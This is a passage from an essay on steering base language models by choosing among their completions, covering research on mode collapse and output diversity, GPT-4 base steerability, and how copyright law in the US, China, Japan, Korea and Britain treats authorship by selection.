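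The most serious finding for anyone who steers by selection is what janus calls attractors, outcomes that the text returns to after a disturbance. janus rewrote part of the reply about bugs to say that some people naively mistake shadows for substance. The model continued sensibly from the new sentence for a while, then ended with exactly the same sentence as before. With a base model, a passage that the person keeps affects everything after it, but near an attractor its effect wears off. The text also returned to the same outcome in a story about a lawyer hired by LaMDA, a Google chatbot. The lawyer kept walking out almost as soon as the story began, and janus got much the same result after branching from a later point.

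janus first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, and named it in the original title. Then several people told janus that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 that way. janus added a correction and apologized for having helped to spread the mistake. OpenAI had in fact trained the model to imitate answers that people had rated highly. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that the narrowing was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in a model trained by reinforcement learning, and that some models of the latter kind were more varied than base models. But reinforcement learning can certainly do it too. OpenAI researchers once trained a model too hard to write positive text, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The correction therefore changes which method was to blame in one case, but janus's observations of the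 model still stand.

### Measurements since then

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, Meta's own tuned version answered 7 most of the time, while the base model spread its answers far more evenly. The models also played hide and seek against a program that knew their probabilities and always searched the most likely spot. The larger base model escaped in 75.5 percent of rounds and Meta's tuned version in 31 percent. A model that hid at random would have escaped in about 86 percent.

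West and Potts also held poetry contests on four topics, each with five short poems from the base model and five from each of two tuned versions. Human judges rated a base poem the most original in all four contests and the most pleasant in none. The base model's typical poem ranked between tenth and eleventh out of 15 for overall preference, yet one of its poems was the judges' favourite in one contest. This pattern is promising for a selector, who can keep only the exceptional poems, though four contests are very few.

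The largest study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. It scored the similarity of the answers on a scale where 1 means practically the same. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

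These scores make the answers look more alike than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, obtained many of the same answers and looked at pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8, because both answers addressed the same request in a similar style. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, but nobody has measured how similar human answers to the same requests would be.

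Schaeffer and colleagues' own experiment is more useful to a selector because it counts ideas. They asked 15 recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the answers that gave a single metaphor, 85 percent used a river. If one model used rivers that often, five completions from it would all use a river about 45 percent of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so a selector would have more to choose from on most topics.

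The best figures for fiction come from Karouzos and colleagues, who generated 16 stories from each prompt. The base model's stories were as varied as 6.9 entirely different stories, and the tuned models' stories were as varied as 2.6. Choosing among 6.9 equally common kinds of story would supply 2.8 bits of information, and choosing among 2.6 would supply 1.4, so tuning roughly halved the information a choice could supply.

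The language model that judged the stories also rated the finished models' much higher, preferring them to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. By that standard, someone generating whole stories with the base model would have to read at least 33 on average to find one that beat a given story from a finished model. Selecting paragraph by paragraph should take much less reading. The base model was also small, and the judge was itself chat-tuned, so it may be biased toward the finished models' style. Still, selection has to make up for a large difference in quality before the base model's extra variety is useful.

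Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues checked this on tasks with right and wrong answers. When they counted only correct answers, 83 percent of the narrowing remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38 percent remained on a programming test. A selector who would reject every looping or incoherent paragraph anyway loses nothing when a model stops producing them.

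### Getting variety from a chat-tuned model

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that needs no further training. The user asks once for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking five times for one joke. Even if the most likely joke is the same every time, the most likely list of five contains different jokes. In tests on poems, stories and jokes, this method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking directly, and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Users can also get stranger answers by asking for ones with a probability below, say, 1 percent.

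Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling seems to come from asking for a list. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, the average was 1.83 for jokes requested one at a time, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for many answers at once, or worse. A list probably works because the earlier items are already in the text when the model writes the next one, which makes a repeat unlikely. West and Potts also found that tuned models covered a range of numbers much more evenly when asked for ten at once, and repeated numbers less often than random draws would.

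*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) concludes that a model may be able to list the possibilities and still fail to draw from them at random. One model answered with the digit 3 in 94.5 percent of 200 runs. This failure matters less in steering by selection, because the person does the choosing. They can ask for five continuations, keep one, and ask for five continuations of that. But these studies measured the variety of separate lists, so we don't know whether that variety would last through fifty choices in a row, or whether the story would drift back to the model's usual ending.

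Rewording the request also helps, though less than it first appears. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts such as one that casts the model as a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 to about 35 percent. However, they could classify fewer answers, and the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

Other researchers want to change the training. *PRISM* (2026) trains models to produce varied answers on demand, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) deals with models that vary too much as well as too little. Developers don't have a strong incentive to adopt such methods. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern's website, points out that the training that causes the narrowing often makes the typical answer much better, while the loss of variety shows only when someone compares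 many outputs.

### The GPT-4 base model

Selectors can have the opposite trouble with an untuned base model. After first using the base version of GPT-4, janus reported that it was much more intelligent than code-davinci-002, and that often all four of its completions were accurate and insightful. Selection should then take much less effort, because a person who no longer has to reject bad writing can choose solely by the direction each completion takes.

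However, janus found GPT-4 base harder to steer. It was less "smooth" than earlier base models, so small changes to the prompt had larger effects. Once the text strongly suggested something, janus couldn't easily redirect the model by choosing or inserting passages that seemed to contradict that suggestion. Someone replying to janus suggested that the model had stronger expectations because it had learned more, and that it inferred more from every detail of the text, including unintended ones.

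Probability theory shows how this could happen. Suppose that, after the opening of a story, an older model gives odds of 4 to 1 for tragedy over comedy, and a newer one gives 99 to 1. The person keeps a passage that is five times as likely in a comedy as in a tragedy. The older model's odds become 4 to 5, so comedy is slightly more likely. The newer model's odds become 99 to 5, which still leaves comedy at about 5 percent. The person would need to keep three such passages to bring the newer model to about the same odds, and fewer of its completions would be comic to begin with.

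The example assumes that the passage is equally strong evidence for both models. But a model that is more sensitive to detail should respond more strongly to the right detail. If one sentence were 500 times as likely in a comedy, it would turn odds of 99 to 1 against comedy into about 5 to 1 in favour. So a more capable model may not be harder to steer overall, but it may need better evidence than a person can easily find among its completions, because most of them will fit the story it already predicts.

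The person can supply that evidence by writing it. janus explains elsewhere that a base model has to be steered through things that exist inside the text, because the model doesn't follow instructions from outside it. An instruction to make the ghost kind would become another line of the story. But the person could present the story as part of an anthology whose introduction praises its gentle ghost, and a capable model would probably then write the ghost as gentle. Typing that sentence or two of introduction is an intervention rather than a selection.

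Other evidence on capability is mixed. West and Potts found that the larger of two Llama base models was worse at producing evenly random numbers but less predictable in both of the games they tried. Neither result measures how well a person can redirect a story. janus's impressions are the most relevant evidence, but they come from one expert user and one model that few people have been able to try. They make it plausible that better base models need different contexts and that less of the steering comes from selection alone. This would weaken janus's claim, based on experience with GPT-3, to be able to steer "without having to write a word".

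### Which base models people can still use

The models that janus learned on are mostly gone. OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002 from general use in March 2023, though it let some researchers keep using it. It replaced the original davinci with davinci-002, another base model. Microsoft's cloud service retired davinci on June 14, 2024 and davinci-002 on January 27, 2025, according to the company's *legacy models*. OpenAI was due to shut down its own davinci-002 on September 28, 2026, according to *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, and the suggested replacements are chat-tuned. OpenAI never put the base version of GPT-4 on general sale but gave access selectively for research, as the question page *impressions from base gpt 4* explains. Some people still had access in June 2026, when coloom's first tree used the model.

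Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are now the main option. Several major releases have included a base version, though OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models of 2025 did not. West and Potts used the base versions of Llama 3.1. *Verbalized Sampling* used the largest of these, with 405 billion parameters, and the base version of the Chinese model GLM 4.5. Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3. The open base models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the best chat-tuned models of late 2026, so a person who insists on a base model will usually have to accept a weaker one.

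A newer base model may also have learned some of the habits that people use base models to avoid. *Generative AI mode collapse* notes that the web now contains so much ChatGPT text that even models without this kind of tuning imitate it. An older base model could therefore produce more varied outputs than a newer one, even though it is worse at almost everything else.

### When selection is still worth the trouble

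A current chat-tuned model is usually the better choice when a person can say what they want. GPT-3 couldn't reliably follow a request for a kind ghost, a Scottish keeper and short sentences, so janus's method made sense in 2020. A good chat-tuned model can now follow that request from one line of instructions. Chat-tuned models are also usually better for factual writing, where variety among wrong answers is useless, and for long documents that have to stay consistent.

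The case for selection is stronger when people would recognize what they want but can't describe it in an instruction. In the study by Vafa and colleagues, people made no detectable progress towards a headline's style when they couldn't use its wording. This advantage doesn't require a base model, since people could also choose among a chat-tuned model's suggestions. But a base model is more likely to produce the quality they want if it is unusual.

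A base model should also suit writers who want to get away from the style of AI assistants. Schaeffer and colleagues' results with reworded prompts suggest that asking a chat-tuned model to be original has only a limited effect. In poetry, for example, tuned models have often rhymed even when imitating Walt Whitman, who almost never did. A few lines of real free verse are usually enough to get a base model to continue in that form, so the writer can use their choices for something more interesting than avoiding rhymes.

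Selection also suits exploration, which is what janus mainly used it for. Someone who doesn't yet know where a story should go has no instruction to give, and benefits from seeing five directions that really differ. They could also ask a chat-tuned model for a list of plots, which would probably be cleaner, but a base model is more likely to offer a plot that the list would have left out.

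## How copyright law treats choosing among outputs

Someone who finds a story by choosing among completions can usually stop others from copying it only if the law treats them as its author. Copyright offices and courts have had to decide whether choosing among a machine's outputs makes a person an author, mostly in disputes about images. In the United States, the test is how much control the person had over the expression, meaning the particular words, lines or colours that convey an idea.

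janus claimed something different, that the ideas in *Language Ex Machina* were mostly janus's own. Copyright doesn't cover ideas, so anyone may write a new essay about quantum poetics. A court could believe everything janus says about the essay and still find that janus has no copyright in its sentences.

### Older rulings on cameras, telephone books and spirits

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), the fullest official treatment of the subject, relies heavily on court rulings much older than generative AI. In Burrow-Giles v. Sarony (1884), a printing company that had copied a photographic portrait of Oscar Wilde argued that the photograph had no author because a machine had made it. The Supreme Court disagreed. It defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin", and cited the photographer's decisions about Wilde's pose, costume,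 draperies and expression.

The photographer made all of those decisions before the camera recorded anything, whereas a person who steers by selection makes most of theirs after the model has produced something to judge. Photographers also pick the best shot from many, but the Court didn't base its ruling on that choice.

Feist v. Rural Telephone (1991) concerned a publisher that had copied listings from a telephone company's directory. The Supreme Court held that hard work alone doesn't earn a copyright. A work needs some creativity, although the amount required is "extremely low". The creativity can lie in how someone selects and arranges material they didn't create, but then the copyright covers only the selection and arrangement. For example, someone who publishes an eccentric list of the hundred best cafés in Paris can stop a rival from copying the list, but can't stop anyone from printing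 a café's address.

An even closer parallel to a Loom text is a case about a book whose words supposedly came from spirits. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that such a book could have copyright only if there was "human selection and arrangement of the revelations", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023). The court upheld the copyright in the compilation but not in the messages themselves. American law would probably treat *Language Ex Machina* in much the same way, with a base model in place of the spirits.

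### Why retrying doesn't count

Copyright in the United States arises automatically when someone records an original work. But American owners need a registration, or a formal refusal of one, before they can sue. The Copyright Office therefore usually judges a work before any court does, though courts can overrule it.

In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office concludes that prompts alone don't make a user the author of an AI system's output, mainly because a prompt is an instruction that conveys an idea, while the system determines how to express it. The Office compares the user to someone who commissions a sculpture. Courts have held that giving an artist detailed directions doesn't make the client a co-author. The client is the author only if the other person's work is "rote or mechanical transcription", as when a printer redrew a set of maps exactly as the plaintiff had specified.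 Dasher, the program that lets people write by pointing at letters, would easily meet this standard, but a model that supplies a paragraph would not.

The Copyright Office tested a detailed prompt on Google's Gemini, asking for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with highly detailed wood. The picture included the cat and the pipe but not the wood, and an unrequested human hand was holding the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different picture.

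In the Copyright Office's view, generating more outputs doesn't strengthen a user's claim to copyright, even if the user revises the prompt each time. The user is "re-rolling" the dice, which produces more outputs to select from but gives no more control over what is in them. Under Feist, the time spent doesn't strengthen the claim either.

Some commenters argued for what lawyers call authorship by adoption, in which a person becomes the author of an accidental result by deciding to keep it. The idea comes from a 1951 case about engravings of old paintings. The court speculated that if a clap of thunder made an engraver's hand slip, the engraver could adopt the resulting variation and copyright it. One commenter likened a user who keeps prompting until the output is right to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas.

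The U.S. Copyright Office rejected this theory, and the theory's critics had better examples than its supporters. The law professor Daniel Gervais imagined going into a gallery to look for a picture of an elephant at sunset, with trees in the distance. If he finds one that fits his idea perfectly, he still hasn't painted it. Adopting one slip added little to the authorship of the engraver, who had made the rest of the engraving, but a user who adopts a whole image has no existing authorship to add to.

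The Office also had to explain why Jackson Pollock was the author of his paintings, since he didn't control exactly where the paint landed. It answered that he chose the colours, the number of layers and the place of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body. It said the issue is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome". A Loom user therefore isn't disqualified because they can't foresee the next five completions, but they have to show that they controlled enough of what ended up in the text.

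The report compares selecting from "uncontrolled options" to tending a living garden, and quotes Columbia University's Kernochan Center as saying that "selection of a single output is not itself a creative act". That statement covers only a single output, so it may not apply to a text built from hundreds of selections. The Office accepts that people can hold copyright in their own contributions to an AI-generated work, including creative changes to the generated material and its creative selection, coordination or arrangement.

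### What the Office has refused and registered

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested the most extreme case when he applied to register an image and listed his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Copyright Office's refusal in 2025 because the Copyright Act requires a human author. The court did not decide whether a person who uses an AI to generate a work can be its author, according to CLL's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules*. Thaler had claimed no creative contribution, so the court didn't need to decide how much would be enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Copyrighting AI And Art* (2026).

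Kris Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* combined human writing with images from the program Midjourney, which offers four images for each prompt. Kashtanova described trying hundreds or thousands of prompts to get the images right. In a February 2023 letter, reproduced at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Copyright Office*, the Copyright Office accepted Kashtanova as the author of the text and of the selection and arrangement of text and images, but not of any individual image. It reasoned that someone who typed the same words into an image search engine wouldn't be the author of the results, however well they matched the person's vision. The Office also relied on the fact that users can't predict Midjourney's images, but it gave that argument much less weight two years later.

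Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a fine art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen entered prompts and revisions at least 624 times, picked and cropped one of the last four images, and then corrected flaws in Photoshop. A U.S. Copyright Office review board found in *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* (2023) that Allen's only contribution to the Midjourney image was the prompt that produced it. Allen could have applied to register only the Photoshop edits, but he refused to exclude the rest of the image.

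Allen sued in September 2024. He argues that more than 600 prompts easily supply the necessary originality and that using AI is no different from using a camera (Brooks, 2026, *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*). The Copyright Office replies that repetition doesn't turn instructions into authorship. Both sides have asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, and it was still pending on November 25, 2026 (Myers, 2026, *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?*). The case could produce the first American ruling on whether prompting and choosing can make someone an author.

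The Office treated *A Single Piece of American Cheese* much more favorably. Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI company Invoke, made the image by generating a picture from a short prompt, then repeatedly marking a region and having the program fill it with something new, a technique called inpainting. Invoke (2025) describes the creative work as deciding where to inpaint and then "selecting from among multiple inpainted images". The Office refused the application in August 2024 but registered the work on January 30, 2025, for the selection, coordination and arrangement of its AI-generated material.

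Keirsey's changes took only ten minutes, according to Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025), and the result looks much like the first image. Winshel (2025), in *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork*, reasonably infers that the threshold for registration isn't high. Effort is irrelevant under *Feist*, so ten minutes of changes could succeed where Allen's 624 prompts had failed. Invoke's claim for Keirsey's image was also narrower than Allen's, covering only the arrangement rather than the whole image.

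The Copyright Office similarly registered a novel that Elisa Shupe wrote with ChatGPT. She applied in October 2023, and the Office registered the book in April 2024 after an initial refusal and an appeal. According to Hogan Lovells' *Windows into the future*, Shupe said that she had modified nearly every sentence, but the Office recognized her only as the author of the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the generated text. The Decoder's *US Copyright Office grants partial copyright for book written with ChatGPT's help* explains that nobody may copy the book without permission, but the copyright doesn't extend to individual sentences and paragraphs.

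### The objection that the Office draws a false line

Edward Lee, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Allen, thinks the Office's distinction between prompting and inpainting is false. In *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025), he argues that inpainting also works through prompts, though he accepts that it gives more direct control over parts of an image. He thinks the only proper test is whether a person made a minimally creative selection, coordination or arrangement, "through whatever means".

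Lee is right that the means of arranging a picture shouldn't matter. If a prompt could place every object exactly where the user wanted it, it would be strange to deny the user copyright in an arrangement that someone who made it with a mouse could claim. The U.S. Copyright Office partly concedes this when it says that future systems might give users enough control through prompts to change its conclusion.

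The Office still has a good answer, based on what each choice leaves in the finished work. When Keirsey inpainted one region, the rest of the image stayed the same, so the final picture contains the results of many separate choices. ChatGPT Is Eating the World puts the number of inpainted elements at 35. When Allen tried a new prompt, Midjourney replaced the whole image, so the earlier choices affected the final one only through what Allen had learned about prompting.

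If each of Allen's 624 attempts produced four images, Allen chose one of about 2,500, which is at most 11.3 bits of selection. A Loom user who chooses among five completions at each step can exceed that total by the fifth choice. The 11.3-bit figure undercounts Allen's contribution because it leaves out the information in the revised prompts, but the Office treats those prompts as instructions.

Giving someone copyright for selecting a single thing also creates a problem. Copyright in a compilation normally leaves each item free for others to use. Rivals can print any address from the café list, for example, as long as they don't copy the list. But a selection of one image is just that image, so copyright in the selection would cover everything the machine drew in it, including details the person never considered.

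Mondaq reports that other critics accuse the Office of refusing, in practice, any work whose expressive elements came from AI, despite promising to judge each case on its facts. They can point to Ankit Sahni, who had a program redraw his photograph of a sunset in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result, and Sahni sued in May 2026. The registrations of Keirsey's image and Shupe's novel count against the accusation, at least in its strongest form. But neither registration covers any generated element on its own, so critics can still make the more modest complaint that people who make AI works get only narrow rights.

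### What American copyright would cover in a Loom text

Shupe's registration is the closest American precedent for a text made by selection, but it isn't a court ruling, so we can only infer how the rules would apply to Loom.

Copyright would probably cover any substantial passage the person typed. When Kashtanova made an image by giving an AI system a hand-drawn picture of a masked face with roses, the U.S. Copyright Office registered the parts of the drawing that were still visible in the output. Typed sentences are even easier to identify, because the model continues from them without changing them. But American law doesn't protect titles and short phrases, so janus would have no copyright in "Natural Language as Executable Code" or in "The last said:" from the lighthouse story.

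A paragraph chosen from five completions would probably have no copyright protection on its own, because choosing it is very similar to choosing one Midjourney image out of four. Cutting its last two sentences wouldn't change much, and Shupe's example suggests that even extensive editing may not be enough. If so, someone could reprint a favourite paragraph of *Language Ex Machina* without janus's permission.

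The sequence as a whole has a much better chance of copyright protection. The U.S. Copyright Office generally refuses to register compilations of only two or three elements, because choosing so few involves too little creativity. The lighthouse passage, with pieces of three completions, might fail for that reason. janus's longest branch took roughly a thousand choices, far more than Keirsey's 35 elements. The Office lists ChatGPT's canvas, which lets users edit a generated text and mark passages for the model to revise, among the tools that can give users control over selection and arrangement. Loom offers finer control in some ways, since a user can cut anywhere and change any token.

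A Loom user seldom arranges anything, because each completion already follows from the text before it, and in this respect the copyright claim is weaker than one in a collage. Keirsey decided where in the picture the cheese would go, and Kashtanova decided which image belonged on which page. A Loom user's claim depends mostly on selection and on decisions about where to cut. That should be enough in principle, since the Office's rule covers selection, coordination "or" arrangement, but the registrations so far rest on all three.

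The selection must also be creative. Rejecting "fog, fog, fog, fog, fog, fog" is hardly more original than listing telephone subscribers alphabetically. Choosing a continuation with a lit lamp over one with a keeper who will not wake is more personal. A person who steers towards a particular story should therefore have a better legal claim than one who only removes bad writing. A person who chooses by rolling dice should have no claim.

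janus could argue that the choices controlled much more than the passages they let in, because every kept passage affects what the model generates next. The Office would probably treat the kept text as one more prompt, which influences the output without determining its expression. On that view, compounding makes a person's taste more visible in the text without making the later sentences theirs. Someone who used Loom like Dasher, picking one token after another to build a sentence they already had in mind, would have a much stronger claim to the sentence itself.

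Winshel points out that the strength of such a copyright will become clear only when courts hear infringement claims. If anyone may copy one paragraph but not the whole essay, a court will eventually have to decide whether someone may copy twenty paragraphs in their original order.

### The saved tree as evidence

Keirsey's application succeeded only after Invoke sent the Office more evidence, including a time-lapse video of the image being made. Invoke says it recorded every decision, and the Office confirmed reviewing the video. Allen declined to disclose any specific prompt, so the review board couldn't consider whether the prompts were creative enough for copyright.

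Loom keeps this kind of record automatically, because it saves the rejected completions. An examiner could see whether the alternatives at each fork differed in substance or only in wording, which matters because choosing among five nearly identical paragraphs is poor evidence of creativity.

A tree could also help an applicant make an accurate claim. Applicants must disclose AI-generated material unless the amount is trivial, and the Office replaced Kashtanova's original registration because that registration hadn't excluded the Midjourney images. A program like coloom, which records who or what produced each passage, would let an applicant identify exactly which words a person typed. The same record could hurt an applicant who exaggerated their contribution if, for example, it showed that they typed three words on a page and accepted the first completion every time.

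The tree doesn't record why a person chose something. Someone could also generate alternatives after finishing the text, to make a lucky first draft look carefully selected. Timestamps or a screen recording would make that harder. Even a genuine and complete tree proves only that the person made the choices. A copyright office or court still has to decide whether those choices count as authorship, and if it considers effort irrelevant, the size of the tree won't help, even at 10,000 pages.

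### China, Britain and elsewhere

In Li v. Liu, the Beijing Internet Court reached nearly the opposite result from the American decision on Allen's image. Li had made a picture with the image program Stable Diffusion and sued Liu for infringement. In November 2023 the court ruled that the picture was protected by copyright and that Li was its author. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the court relied on Li's choice of more than 150 prompts and later adjustments, which it found reflected Li's intellectual achievement and personal expression. The ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts.

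China and the United States both require a human author but disagree about what counts as human expression. The Beijing court treated repeated prompting and adjustment as a way of expressing oneself through the program, while the US Copyright Office likens it to rolling dice repeatedly. A court that followed Li v. Liu might well recognize copyright in a carefully steered Loom text, possibly including its individual sentences. This is also an inference, and janus's method fits the ruling imperfectly because Li supplied many prompts, while janus typed very little. Janus would have to persuade the court that a long series of selections reflects a person's expression just as well as prompts do.

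Japan's guidelines of May 2024 list four factors for deciding whether an AI-generated work has copyright: the amount and content of the user's instructions, the number of attempts, the user's selection from several outputs, and any later additions or corrections. A Loom user would typically have given few instructions but made many attempts and selections, though the list doesn't settle how much each factor counts. South Korea's guidance of 2023 is closer to the American position. It allows registration of a compilation if someone has creatively selected and rearranged the AI's output. The rearrangement requirement could be a problem for a text whose passages remain in the order in which the model generated them.

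Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 took a different approach, decades before programs like Loom existed. It gave copyright to works "generated by computer in circumstances such that there is no human author", and treated the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating the work as its author. Protection lasted 50 years from when the work was made. Hong Kong, India and New Zealand adopted similar provisions.

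The British government reviewed the rule in 2021, found no court decisions that applied it to AI, and kept it. In December 2024 it opened a new consultation that included computer-generated works. Under the rule as it stood then, a Loom user would have had a strong claim to be the person who made the arrangements, since they started the session, typed the opening and decided what to continue. The company that trained the model might have disputed this, but it had no part in making that particular text.

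The British rule would have given janus a copyright even if a court agreed with those who say the model wrote *Language Ex Machina* and janus only chose among its outputs. If the court instead found that janus's choices amounted to human authorship, the rule wouldn't have applied, and janus could have claimed an ordinary copyright.
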